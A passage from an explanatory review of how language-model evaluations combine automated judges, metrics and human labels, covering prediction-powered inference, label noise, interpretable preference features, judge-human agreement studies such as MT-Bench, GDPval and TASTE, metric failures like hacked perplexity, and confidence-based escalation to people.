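Unlike PPI, this correction still works when the mix of right and wrong answers changes. For example, a developer may have collected human labels when the model was right 30% of the time and now want to evaluate a version that is right 50% of the time. PPI assumes that the judge's average error has stayed the same, but that error depends on the mix. Lee and colleagues' method assumes only that the two rates have stayed the same. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) found the same trade-off with another method, which learns to translate the judge's scores into human ones. That method needed fewer labels than the two-rate correction, but when 30% or 70% of the answers in the labeled sample were good, it was off by 14 points, while the two-rate correction stayed within 1 point.

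Some evaluations need a pass-or-fail decision instead of an estimate. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's failure rate is below a set limit, while keeping the risk of wrongly certifying a model to about 5%. If the limit is 25% and the judge flags 90% of failures and 10% of good answers, a model exactly at the limit would have 30% of its answers flagged. A model passes if the judge flags clearly fewer than that. The required margin is wider when few human labels are available to measure the judge's rates.

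Feng and colleagues derive an exact condition for when this test is more likely than one using human labels alone to certify a model that should pass. For a model that really fails 15% of the time, the judge just described doesn't meet the condition, but a judge that wrongly flags only 5% of good answers would. In their experiments, tests that use PPI were usually more powerful. All of them were still much less powerful than a test given the judge's exact error rates, so much of the lost power comes from having to estimate how often the judge is wrong.

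A developer can also choose which outputs people review. In Kim's two-stage design, the judge scores every output, and people then review a random sample, with a higher sampling rate for the kinds of output where the judge predicts human labels poorly. Weighting each reviewed output to account for its chance of selection keeps the estimate unbiased. In one example, ρ² is 0.8 for half of 1,000 outputs and 0.3 for the other half. The best plan is to review 33 of the first kind and 61 of the second, which is as precise as reviewing 200 without a judge. By Kim's formula, reviewing both kinds at the same rate would take about 101 reviews for the same precision. Most of the reduction therefore comes from having a judge at all, and in Kim's comparisons uneven sampling cut the number of reviews by at most another 12.9%.

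Most of these methods require a sampling plan fixed in advance. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends PPI to cases where earlier results determine which two models people compare next.

Another way around the factor-of-two theorem is to accept some bias. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) restricts the judge's error rates to a plausible range, which reduces the estimate's variance but biases it if the range is wrong. This lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9%, and by up to about 30% when outputs were grouped by the judge's confidence. The gains were largest with few human labels.

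### When the human label is wrong

All of these corrections assume the human labels are correct. Suppose a judge is perfect, 80% of a model's answers are good, and people mislabel a random 10% of both good and bad answers. People then label 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20% = 74% of the answers as good. PPI attributes the 6-point gap to the judge and lowers the judge's correct figure of 80% to 74%. The two-rate correction also gives 74%, because it counts each human mistake as an error by the judge.

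*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows how to undo this if the developer knows how often people err. The method requires human and automated errors to be independent for answers of the same true quality. A shared bias breaks that requirement. If people and the judge both accept too many long answers, to the same degree, the average difference between their judgments is zero and the correction leaves the whole bias in place.

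When the target is simply the average rating, as it may be for style or helpfulness, differences between raters don't bias the result, but they do limit what a judge can save. Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, used essentially the same estimator as PPI five years earlier and separated this variation from the metric's own failings. In their version the multiplier is:

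**(1 + γ) / (1 − ρ² + γ)**

Here ρ is the metric's correlation with the average rating over many people, and γ is the variance between ratings of the same output divided by the variance of the average rating across outputs. If γ is 1, even a metric that correlates perfectly with the average rating saves only half the labels.

The same holds for the invented ratings from the first section, whose variance split into 40, 15, 25 and 20 units. The automated signal predicts 40% of the variance in one person's ratings, so 600 ratings with the signal are as informative as 1,000 without it. With a better signal that also captured the 15 units of shared residual, we would still need 450 ratings, even though by construction people would agree on nothing that the signal missed.

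Chaganty and colleagues collected 10,000 human judgments of automatic summaries and answers to questions. Their metrics mostly counted the words that an output shared with a reference text, and often gave low scores to correct answers that used different words. Using the metrics reduced the number of human labels needed by only 7% to 13%. The researchers estimated that these metrics would have multiplied the effective number of labels by 1.4 to 1.7 if the raters had been perfectly consistent, and that a perfect metric would have multiplied it by 2.4 to 7.3 with the actual raters. Inconsistent raters can also make the reduction small, so a small reduction is only weak evidence that people notice something the metric misses.

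Having people correct summaries instead of rating them helped. For ratings of overall quality on a three-point scale, γ was 1.00. It fell to 0.36 when the measure was how much people changed in correcting a summary. But each corrected summary cost about $0.40, compared with $0.15 for ratings, and the amount of editing is not quite the same thing as quality.

### When a metric ranks systems better than people do

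If a developer only wants to know which of two systems is better, a biased metric can be more reliable than a small sample of human ratings. Suppose two translation systems have true average ratings that differ by 2 points out of 100, and individual ratings have a standard deviation of 25. With 100 ratings per system, the worse system would come out ahead about 29% of the time. A metric with no random error that overrated the worse system by 1 point relative to the better one would still pick the better one every time. If it overrated the worse system by 3 points, it would be wrong every time, and more data wouldn't help.

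Wei and Jia (2021), in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, compared automatic metrics with human judgments on 1,324 pairs of machine translation systems. BERTScore, a metric that uses a language model to compare a translation with a reference translation, picked the better system about as reliably as 600 human judgments per system. Detecting a 1-point difference between systems would take at least 10,000 judgments, even from raters with no noise, because translations vary in quality. The five best Chinese-to-English systems in a 2019 competition were less than 3 points apart.

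The metrics did much worse on summaries. The best one disagreed with the human ranking on about 30% of pairs, compared with 10% for BERTScore on translations. Nearly all of the error on summaries was bias, which a larger test set would not remove.

Wei and Jia assume that the crowdworkers and researchers who rated the translations were right on average. They acknowledge that professional linguists notice errors that crowdworkers miss, and that asking about grammar instead of meaning changed the ranking of systems. They also cite Freitag and colleagues, who found that some metrics agreed with professional linguists more closely than crowdworkers did. A developer who used the crowdworkers' labels to correct those metrics might have made them agree less with the linguists.

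## Predicting human preferences from features, benchmarks and reward models

A reward model trained on enough preference pairs can predict many new choices, but it outputs only a score, without an explanation. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) measured how much of this predictive power a few plainly named features can reproduce. If features such as "uses bullet points" and "refuses the request" account for most of it, a developer can see what a language model would learn from the data before training it.

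### Describing choices with a few features

The method first analyzes pairs of answers without using people's choices. A text-embedding model turns each answer into 1,536 numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers. Subtracting one answer's numbers from the other's captures how the two differ, but people can't interpret the result. To make it interpretable, Movva and colleagues train a *sparse autoencoder*, a small neural network trained to reconstruct the difference from 32 features, using only about four of them for any one pair. Because of that restriction, many of the features represent a recognizable difference, such as a list in one answer and paragraphs in the other.

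Next, GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and writes a short description of what separates the two answers. To check the description, a smaller model applies it to 300 other pairs and marks which answer fits it better. The researchers keep the feature only if these marks correlate significantly with the feature's values. About 20 of the 32 features pass in a typical dataset.

Only the last step uses people's choices. A logistic regression predicts the choice from a feature and the difference in word count, which shows how the feature relates to an answer's chance of winning when length is held constant. This relationship is only a correlation, so a voter who picked the answer with headings may have picked it for something else that tends to come with headings.

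Movva and colleagues applied this to seven datasets:

- LMArena, the voting site also called Chatbot Arena, whose visitors write their own prompts
- Community Alignment, in which one model wrote four answers meant to express diverse values
- HH-RLHF, Anthropic's data for training a helpful and harmless assistant
- PRISM, the dataset with the question about South Africa's president
- Reddit comments, where the preferred comment had at least twice as many upvotes as the other
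- PKU-SafeRLHF, which concerns safety
- the preference data used to train the Tulu 3 models

They removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as math and coding problems, because correctness may determine which response people choose, and embeddings probably don't encode correctness. The results therefore don't cover most questions that a test suite or answer key could score.

To measure prediction they used the *AUC*. Take one pair in which the person chose the answer labeled A and another in which the person chose B. The AUC is the chance that the predictor gives A a higher probability in the first pair than in the second. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. For comparison, they also fine-tuned a reward model from Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model that reads the full text. They report these results for five of the datasets:

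| Dataset | Named features | Full embeddings | Reward model | Features' share of the reward model's gain over guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.716 | 93% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.769 | 70% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.789 | 30% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.833 | 65% |
| Average | 0.672 | 0.703 | 0.766 | 67% |

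On LMArena, for example, the features gain 0.200 over guessing and the reward model gains 0.216, so the features achieve 93% of the reward model's gain. The average is 67%. The same calculation against the full embeddings gives 84%, so compressing 1,536 numbers into about four active features loses fairly little predictive power.

Both percentages are shares of what another predictor predicted, not of what people wanted, and that predictor was far from perfect. The table does show that the reward model predicts some of what the features miss, so not all of it is noise. The gap is widest on HH-RLHF. Movva and colleagues suggest that the features may lack information about how an answer fits its question, including whether it is correct. When they let the embedding-based predictor combine question and answer, its AUC on HH-RLHF rose from 0.647 to 0.674, which closed only a small part of the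 gap.

A dataset also can't reveal a preference about something on which its answers never differ. If every answer is polite, for example, the labels won't show that people care about politeness. Raters for PRISM and Community Alignment received the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 models and differed mostly in style, tone and willingness to answer, while Community Alignment's differed more in content, such as luxury versus budget travel.

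### Which preferences look like bias

Refusals had the strongest effect on LMArena, lowering an answer's predicted chance of winning by 31 percentage points. Headings, lists and bold type raised it by 19. In the pairs where the refusal feature was strong, Movva and colleagues found that one model had correctly refused a toxic request and the other had often complied. Voters overwhelmingly chose the answer that complied. In HH-RLHF, by contrast, going along with a violent or illegal request lowered an answer's chances by 14 points. Preferences about tone also differed between datasets, with flippant jokes helping an answer on Reddit and LMArena but hurting it in HH-RLHF.

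Movva and colleagues then reversed the labels on the 1,000 LMArena pairs where the refusal feature was strongest and trained a reward model on the resulting data. Accuracy rose from 8.9% to 46.2% on the safety questions of RewardBench 2, a test of reward models where guessing scores 25%. The paper's summary reports this rise of 37 percentage points as a 37% gain. Accuracy on other subjects, such as math and following instructions, did not measurably change.

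A bias, in the sense used here, is something people would disown on reflection, so the shared dislike of refusals may not be one. A visitor who asks for toxic content and votes for the model that supplies it may know exactly what they want. The objection is that other people could be harmed, or that the developer doesn't want to build such a model. By reversing the labels, the researchers replaced the voters' judgment with their own, and the safety score went up because the benchmark reflects a similar judgment. That decision may well be right, but the votes couldn't have justified it. It rests on a normative assumption of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann say any such inference needs.

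In Community Alignment, stressing environmental sustainability lowered an answer's chances of being preferred by 34 points, although 75% of the raters described themselves as politically center or left. Raters probably disliked the digression rather than sustainability itself, since the pairs suggest that the prompts had nothing to do with the topic. A reward model trained on these labels could still penalize answers for stressing sustainability on questions where the environment matters.

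HH-RLHF poses a similar risk. Its raters marked answers down by 14 points for expressing uncertainty or deflecting. They may have wanted a direct answer where one was available, which is reasonable, but a model can learn from the same labels never to admit doubt. Whether such a preference counts as bias or as information about values depends on how broadly the trained model applies it.

Formatting is partly a matter of personal taste. Most Community Alignment raters preferred lists to paragraphs, and one explained that a list made a bike route easier to follow, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. No other feature's effect varied as much from person to person. When Movva and colleagues gave frequent raters their own weight for this feature, learned from up to 16 of their conversations, the AUC of predictions on their remaining conversations improved by up to 1.1%. The data were too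 sparse to estimate personal weights for many features at once, so this small gain is weak evidence of how much personal taste affects preferences overall.

Some raters had written explanations of their choices, which the method did not use. According to an automated judge, 60% of these explanations matched at least one of the pair's four active features. With four randomly chosen inactive features, the match rate was 33%, which means much of the agreement would have occurred by chance.

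### Putting preferences into words

*Constitutional AI* is a training method in which a language model judges outputs by a written list of principles. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) instead starts with existing choices between pairs of outputs and looks for the list that best reproduces them. A language model reads each pair and proposes principles that would explain the choice. The method merges near-duplicates, tests each remaining principle on the data, and keeps those that predict more choices correctly than incorrectly and apply to at least a tenth of the pairs. An automated judge then uses the finished list to choose between outputs in new pairs.

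The list hardly helped on ordinary human preferences because GPT-4o already agreed with most of those preferences, so Findeis and colleagues reversed all the labels. GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed labels without a list. When given a list drawn from just 65 pairs, it agreed with 66% of the reversed labels on pairs it had not seen. The lists can also describe groups. Among PRISM raters, people born in one region had ranked the model Mistral-7b unusually high, and their list favored concise answers. People from another region had ranked Llama-2-7b low, and their lists often asked for more detail. The two groups had only 30 and 80 pairs, too few to set any aside for testing.

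Findeis and colleagues caution that quite different lists of principles can explain the same choices equally well, and that a principle may fit the choices without having been anyone's reason. Movva and colleagues compared the top ten features or principles from each method on each of five datasets. They found that 43 of their 50 features significantly predicted choices, compared with 28 of 50 principles from Inverse Constitutional AI. The principles for LMArena left out two important patterns, the dislike of refusals and the taste for formatting. Each method added something when the researchers combined them, and the principles tended to be broader than the features.

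Asking the person is another way to choose between explanations. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) had a language model list reasons for choosing either option in many pairs and condense them into ten dimensions, such as "privacy" for moral dilemmas or "emotional depth" for movies. Then 450 people judged dilemmas and 449 chose movies, making 20 choices each. Twenty choices are far too few to fit thousands of embedding values. A preference model restricted to the ten named dimensions predicted held-out choices better than one restricted to ten random dimensions, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for movies.

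Some participants also saw what the model had inferred from each choice and could confirm or remove each inference. This raised accuracy by another 4.5 points for dilemmas. It didn't help for movies (the estimate was −0.7), yet participants clearly preferred the profile that included their feedback. So people can prefer a description of their tastes that predicts their choices no better than the alternative. The method was also weaker on language-model answers, the kind of data that trains chatbots, where fifteen dimensions captured only 6% of the variation, compared with 15% to 17% in the other domains.

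Several newer systems use written criteria directly as a reward model. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) has a model propose five sets of criteria for each labeled pair and keeps the sets that lead a checker to the original choice. *Open Rubric System* (2026) reports that its criteria match human preferences better than strong reward models that output a single score. This is consistent with the gap in the table above because here a language model reads both answers and interprets the criteria, so what it has learned about human preferences also contributes to the prediction.

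### Length

Movva and colleagues control for length because people's preference for longer answers is well known, from work by Singhal and colleagues among others. Without the control, the preferences include features that effectively just describe an answer as longer.

Findeis and colleagues tested the preference for long answers with a deliberately unflattering rule: pick the answer that "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity". An automated judge following this rule matched 57.1% of human choices on Chatbot Arena, 57.7% on PRISM and 52.2% on AlpacaEval, where 50% is chance. The rule is a weak predictor, but it applies to almost every pair on Chatbot Arena and PRISM. A rule favoring numbered lists applied to only 18% of PRISM pairs but was right on 72% of those.

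A longer answer may win because it is padded or because it is more complete, and a statistical control for length can't separate the two. If people choose an answer because it covers a step that the other omits, the control removes some of that advantage as an effect of length. In *RSI Arena* (2026), which collected blind votes on ten models, adjusting for style cut the gap between the best and worst models from 365 rating points to 208. But the three lowest-rated models often gave short answers, and voters preferred complete, detailed ones, so some of the 157 points removed may have reflected real differences in quality.

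### Why rankings are easier to predict than choices

Developers often want to know which model people will prefer overall, and they can sometimes predict this from benchmark scores. *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Koura et al., 2025) compared 160 benchmark scores with 55 human scores for four Llama 2 chat models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The human scores came from 2,104 annotators, who compared each model with GPT-3.5 on 11,291 single exchanges and 2,081 longer conversations. At least three people judged each comparison.

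Most benchmarks correlated strongly with most human scores. For safety and two kinds of adversarial prompt, however, models with better benchmark scores tended to get worse human ratings. For language assistance and open question answering, there was little relationship between the two. Schaeffer and colleagues also fitted a linear formula to three of the four models and used it to predict the human scores of the fourth. Most predictions were close.

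Four models are very few, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge. If two unrelated measures are normally distributed, every correlation between −1 and 1 is equally likely with four models, so a fifth of the time the correlation will be above 0.8 or below −0.8. The four models also came from one family and differed mainly in size, so any two measures that improve with size will correlate. The researchers found that three underlying dimensions account for all the correlations, but data from four models cannot yield more than three.

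*RSI Arena* offers a somewhat better test. Across its ten models, overall benchmark progress correlated with human ratings at 0.73, and a correlation needs to be about 0.65 to be distinguishable from chance. Among individual benchmarks, the best predictors were WildBench (0.95) and Arena-Hard (0.85), which both use automated judges to imitate human ratings of chat answers. The science tests SciCode and GPQA, which are more objective, also did well, at 0.82 and 0.77, but two sets of competition math problems had correlations of only 0.10 and −0.30.

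These correlations are much higher than anyone achieves for single choices, and averaging explains most of the difference. Suppose people prefer model A's answer to model B's 60% of the time. Someone who knows only this can predict a single vote with 60% accuracy. But A will be ahead after 25 votes about 85% of the time, and after 100 votes about 97%.

The same thing happens with ratings. Suppose the true average ratings of many systems have a standard deviation of 5 points, and individual ratings within each system have a standard deviation of 25. A metric that equals each system's true average will correlate with individual ratings at only 5 / √(5² + 25²) = 0.20. If each system receives 1,000 ratings, the standard error of its average is 25 / √1000 = 0.8 points, and the same metric correlates with the averages at 0.99. A metric can therefore correlate highly with systems' average ratings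 and still barely predict which of two particular answers a person will like.

An overall ranking may poorly predict which model a particular person will like. *SlopBench* (2026) cites work by Garbacea and colleagues, who fitted separate rankings for 115 Arena voters. On average, these personal rankings correlated with the overall ranking at only 0.04 using the Bradley–Terry model, but at 0.43 using Elo ratings. Such a large difference between methods suggests that the personal rankings are partly noise, so neither number reliably measures how much tastes differ.

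The voters' shared dislike of refusals also affects the overall ranking. Movva and colleagues recalculated the Arena ratings of 30 models after reversing the 1,000 refusal labels, and 16 ratings moved by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro. On the Elo scale, a gain of that size raises a model's expected win rate against a previously equal opponent from 50% to 66%.

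### A metric that breaks on unusual systems

A metric can rank ordinary systems sensibly and still give an excellent score to a very bad one. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (Franca and Tong, 2026) demonstrates this with diffusion language models, which refine many words at once instead of writing them in order. Researchers usually score these models by *generative perplexity*. They feed the generated text to an older language model, GPT-2, and measure how well it predicts each successive token (a word or part of a word). A perplexity of 20 means GPT-2 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Lower scores count as better.

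The logarithm of the score splits into two terms:

**log perplexity = (H(G) + D(G‖R)) / L**

L is the number of tokens in a text. H(G) is the entropy of the generator G, which measures how varied its texts are. D(G‖R) measures how far the distribution of those texts is from that of the scoring model R, which is GPT-2. The score therefore improves when the generator's distribution moves closer to GPT-2's, but also when its texts become less varied. A generator gets the best possible score by always outputting the single text to which GPT-2 assigns the highest probability.

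Franca and Tong built a text generator that needs no training. It lists the 400 most common tokens in order of frequency, beginning with a comma, "the" and a period, and repeats the list until the text is long enough, so it always produces the same nonsense. Its perplexity was 19.6, the second best of 16 generators and better than all but one of the trained models. It also ranked first for the variety of tokens within each sample, which researchers often measure to check for repetitive text.

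Three of four automated judges placed this generator and three similar ones below every trained model. Nine people also compared short passages, but only from the 12 trained models and from real text. CoBit-M had the best perplexity of all but came ninth of the 12 in their ratings. The models with the next best perplexities, Plaid and ELF-M, received the two highest ratings, and across the trained models the published figures give a rank correlation of about 0.66 between perplexity and the human ratings. The best automated judge reached 0.67. Both correlations are rough because there were only 300 human comparisons.

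So a developer who had checked perplexity against people's ratings of these 12 models would have found reasonable agreement and no warning about the nonsense generator. But people had trained these models to write English, so the agreement is little evidence about systems that get a low perplexity some other way. A developer who selects or trains models for low perplexity is likely to come across such systems.

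People who rate one passage at a time also can't tell when a generator produces the same passage every time. Franca and Tong point out that any method that scores texts one by one has this weakness, and they recommend adding measures of variety across samples. These automated measures can detect repetition that the human ratings miss.

### Missing information or noise

On Community Alignment, the 3-billion-parameter reward model predicted 68.6% of held-out choices, and a version with 8 billion parameters predicted 68.7%. One might conclude that the other 31% is noise, since a larger model gained almost nothing. But accuracy against one label per pair can't establish that. Suppose a reward model predicts 70% of choices. At least three explanations are possible, and they differ only in what would happen if someone judged the same pairs again:

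| Why the model misses 30% of choices | Same person agrees with their earlier choice | Two people agree |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone leans the same way but picks at random 70–30 | 58% | 58% |
| 70% of people always pick one answer and 30% always pick the other | 100% | 58% |
| Everyone picks the correct answer, which the model identifies 70% of the time | 100% | 100% |

The 58% is the chance that two independent choices match (0.7² + 0.3²). In the last row, the missing 30% is the information a developer would want to keep paying people to provide. A dataset with a single label per pair looks the same in all three cases.

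Researchers often call the unexplained part of human preferences noise. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) counts every human choice that contradicts a programmed reward as label noise. In two sets of choices about a simulated robot hand handling a pen, the noise rates were 60% and 55%. Random choices would contradict the reward about 50% of the time. Unless the excess is due to chance in a small sample, the raters were consistently judging by something the reward didn't measure, or preferring the opposite of what it favored.

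Several labels per item allow a better estimate of how accurate any predictor could be. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) makes this estimate from the disagreement among annotators, and it becomes more precise with more annotators per item. For GoEmotions, a dataset in which people label the emotions in short texts, the paper attributes at least about 33% of the error to a limit that no model could overcome. That limit reflects stable differences between annotators as well as carelessness.

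## Comparing automated judges with agreement between people

When several people label the same items, researchers can use the agreement between them as a baseline for an automated judge. Usually, the judge and the people see the same pairs of outputs and pick the better one in each. The researchers then calculate how often the judge agrees with a randomly chosen person and how often two randomly chosen people agree. If the two percentages are about equal, developers often conclude that the judge can do the people's job.

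### Agreement and luck

*Raw agreement* is the share of items that get the same label from both raters. Some labels match by luck, especially when nearly every item gets the same label. Suppose two reviewers look at 100 answers and each accepts 90. Both accept 82 and both reject 2, so they agree on 84%. If each had accepted a random 90%, they would still have agreed on about 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

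**kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by luck) / (1 − agreement expected by luck)**

For these reviewers, kappa is 0.02 / 0.18 = 0.11, where 0 means agreement no better than luck and 1 means perfect agreement. If two other reviewers each accept 50 of 100 answers and agree on 80, luck alone would give 50% agreement, so their kappa is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60. They agree less often than the first two, but you could predict one's verdicts from the other's much better.

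Researchers often use correlations to compare scores on a scale. If an automated judge scores every answer exactly one point higher than a person does, the rank correlation is a perfect 1, although the scores never match.

People also have to label enough answers to make any of these figures reliable. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) reduces the labeling needed by drawing 20 random samples and choosing the one on which the judge's agreement with other language models is closest to its agreement with them on the full dataset. People then label only that sample. Across 15 datasets, this cut the error in the estimated reliability by an average of 18.7% compared with labeling a random sample. The method assumes that a sample typical of how models agree with each other is also typical of how the judge agrees with people. This assumption is less likely to hold if the models share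 an error.

### GPT-4 and the MT-Bench result

Automated judges became popular after *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reported that GPT-4 agreed with people more often than people agreed with each other. The paper's test, MT-Bench, has 80 two-part questions on writing, math, coding and other subjects. Six models answered them, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared the answers. GPT-4 judged each pair of answers in both orders, and a changed verdict counted as a tie.

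With ties left out, GPT-4 and a person agreed 85% of the time on the first part of each question, and two people agreed 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%. The better-known 85% covers only about 64% of the comparisons between GPT-4 and a person, probably the easier ones.

Agreement also depended on the gap in quality between the two models that wrote the answers, ranging from about 70% when they were closely matched to nearly 100% when one was much better. The average covered models ranging from LLaMA-13B, which had no training as an assistant, to GPT-4 itself. Developers usually want to compare models that are much closer in quality.

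When people disagreed with GPT-4, Zheng and colleagues showed them GPT-4's judgment. People called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their choice in 34%. Some of the disagreement may therefore have come from mistakes that people would recognize on reflection. But GPT-4's explanation may also have persuaded them, and the study had no comparison group that read an equally fluent argument for the opposite verdict.

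### Professional work and research proposals

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) made a similar comparison for work from 44 occupations. Tasks in this OpenAI benchmark take a professional seven hours on average. Graders from the relevant occupation compared a model's work with a human professional's, without labels showing which was which, and typically spent over an hour on each comparison. An automated grader based on GPT-5 compared the same work.

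Each grader's verdict counts as 1 if the grader prefers the model's work, 0 if they prefer the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement is 1 minus the difference between two verdicts, so a tie paired with a win for either side scores 0.5. Agreement averaged 65.7% between the automated grader and a professional, and 70.8% between two professionals.

The gap of about 5 points looks small partly because chance accounts for so much of both figures. On this measure, two graders who gave random verdicts in the same proportions would agree at least 50% of the time. The automated grader is 15.7 points above 50% and a second professional is 20.8 points above it, so the grader's margin is about three quarters of the professional's. That share would be lower if chance agreement were above 50%.

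Patwardhan and colleagues did not report kappa, saying it is less suited to ordered scores, although a weighted version exists for them. Correcting for chance agreement would have helped, because agreement was highest for the weakest models, whose work graders rarely preferred. If a model loses 80% of its comparisons with no ties, two graders choosing at random in those proportions would agree 68% of the time.

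The agreement figures also leave out 12 of the 220 published tasks because the automated grader could not grade them reliably. Some required internet access or used programming languages that the grader could not run. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend grading by human experts and don't consider the automated grader a full substitute.

Automated judges did much worse on AI safety research proposals. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models prefer the same proposals as experienced safety researchers. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' labels on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers.

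Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their scores in pairs and then revised those scores. Researchers from different discussion pairs agreed on the better proposal only 53% of the time before the discussions and 49% afterward, so discussion alone did not help. Baig and colleagues therefore kept only pairs of proposals for which one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and had given scores at least two points apart. They treated that researcher's preference as the correct answer. The 77% comes from comparing this preference with scores from researchers who hadn't discussed those proposals with that person.

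The resulting benchmark is small, and one researcher supplied about 40% of the correct answers. If all 19 tested models guessed independently, the best would score about 60% by luck. Fable 5 may still have some real ability, since its score rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer. The other 18 models scored within the range that guessing would usually produce.

The most useful result is that Fable 5 was right on only 64% of the 63 pairs where most of the other researchers' scores supported the label. One commenter on *TASTE* objected that the researchers had only about 10 minutes per proposal and that Fable 5 used few tokens and could not search the web. Both might have chosen differently with more time and information.

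| Comparison | Judge and a person | Two people | Expected by luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, first part, ties left out | 85% | 81% | 50% |
| MT-Bench, first part, ties included | 66% | 63% | 33% |
| GDPval | 65.7% | 70.8% | at least 50% |
| TASTE, selected pairs | 60% | 77% | 50% |

### Checkable answers and matters of taste

Agreement can be much higher when the question has a factual answer. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, the experts who annotated AI agents' records agreed with an automated pipeline on 95.7% of items.

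Even for factual questions, a judge may need a reference answer. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 grade pairs of answers to ten math questions, showing each pair in both orders. In 14 of the 20 trials, the answers it was grading misled it into accepting a wrong one as correct, including on problems it could solve when asked separately. The number fell to 6 when GPT-4 had to solve the problem before grading, and to 3 when it solved the problem separately and was then given its own solution as a reference.

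Research proposals have no reference answer, and the researchers disagreed about them for several reasons. Baig and colleagues used a language model to classify these reasons from transcripts of the researchers' discussions. In 17% of cases someone had misread the proposal, and in 9% someone didn't know about earlier work. Another 23% came from different expectations, for example about how well a technique would work in new situations, and 21% from different views on how much importance, novelty and feasibility should count. More careful reading would remove the misreadings, and experiments could settle some of the different expectations, but neither would settle how much novelty should count.

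Splitting a verdict into criteria lets people check more of it. In *HealthBench*, another OpenAI benchmark from 2025, physicians wrote criteria for answers to health questions, and a language model checks whether an answer meets each one. But a judge could match physicians on every criterion and still reach a different overall verdict if it weighted them differently. Raw agreement can also be misleading when nearly every answer meets a criterion, as with the reviewers who each accepted 90 of 100 answers.

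*Readability Reconsidered* (Belem, Glenn and colleagues, 2025) tested automated judges on a single criterion, how difficult a text is to read. For explanations written or selected by people, the best judge had a rank correlation of 0.73 with human labels, compared with 0.59 for the best traditional formula. For explanations written by GPT-4, the best judge reached 0.53, and counting syllables reached 0.47. People tended to label GPT-4's longer explanations as more advanced, so length alone predicted much of their labeling. The paper doesn't report a comparable correlation between people, so the 0.53 could reflect a poor judge or raters who disagreed with each other.

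### Errors that people may share

An automated judge's errors lower its agreement with people unless people make the same errors, in which case the errors can raise it. For example, a judge that favors long answers will match people more often if they do too, so correcting this bias could make the judge look worse.

Zheng and colleagues tested how length affects automated judges by taking 23 answers that contained numbered lists and adding a reworded copy of each list, with no new information. GPT-4 preferred the padded version in 2 cases, while GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred it in 21. People also tend to choose longer answers, as the preference data in the previous section show. But the researchers didn't show these padded answers to people, so we don't know whether people would have made the same mistake. Someone who likes longer answers because they are more complete might easily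 notice that a list repeats itself.

Judges can also favor an answer because of its position. When Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of very similar answers in both orders, it gave the same verdict for 65% of pairs and favored whichever answer came first for 30%. Claude-v1 gave the same verdict for only 24%. The answers were sometimes indistinguishable even to people, who may favor a position too. Order still affects newer models. On TASTE, reversing it changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Developers can reduce this error by averaging the results from both orders, but that doesn't make the judge accurate. The models most affected by order tended to do worse on TASTE even after averaging.

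Judges may also favor their own writing. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 favored its own by about 25%. Both also favored some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favor itself, so Zheng and colleagues considered the evidence inconclusive. GDPval adds some evidence. Its grader, which uses an OpenAI model, agreed with professionals less often on work by capable OpenAI models. The difficulty of distinguishing strong models' work from a professional's probably doesn't fully explain this result. That difficulty lowers agreement between people too, and the grader came closer to the level of human agreement on other companies' models.

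Models also made errors on TASTE by considering the question that had prompted the proposals. Both the researchers and the models had instructions to judge each proposal on its merits, not on how well it answered that question. But when two proposals answered the same question, the models' explanations relied on it 42% of the time. Hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 percentage points, though on only 18 pairs.

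### Leaving uncertain cases to people

A developer can use a judge only when it is likely to agree with people. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, developed a method that does this with a statistical guarantee. The method works in three steps:

1. A language model judges each pair several times, typically five. Each time, it first sees a few examples of human choices, from a different annotator where possible. Its confidence is the average probability it gives to the answer it prefers overall.
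2. On about 500 pairs with human labels, the researchers start with a very high confidence threshold and gradually lower it. At each threshold, they calculate an upper limit on how often the judge disagrees with people on the pairs it is confident about.
3. They stop at the lowest threshold for which that limit has stayed below the allowed rate, such as 15%.

The judge then gives verdicts only on pairs for which its confidence is above the threshold. If new pairs come from the same source as the labeled ones, this procedure has at least a 90% chance of producing a judge that meets the target. To save money, Jung and colleagues start with a cheap model and pass a pair to a stronger one only when the cheap model's confidence is too low. If the strongest model's confidence is also too low, the method gives no verdict.

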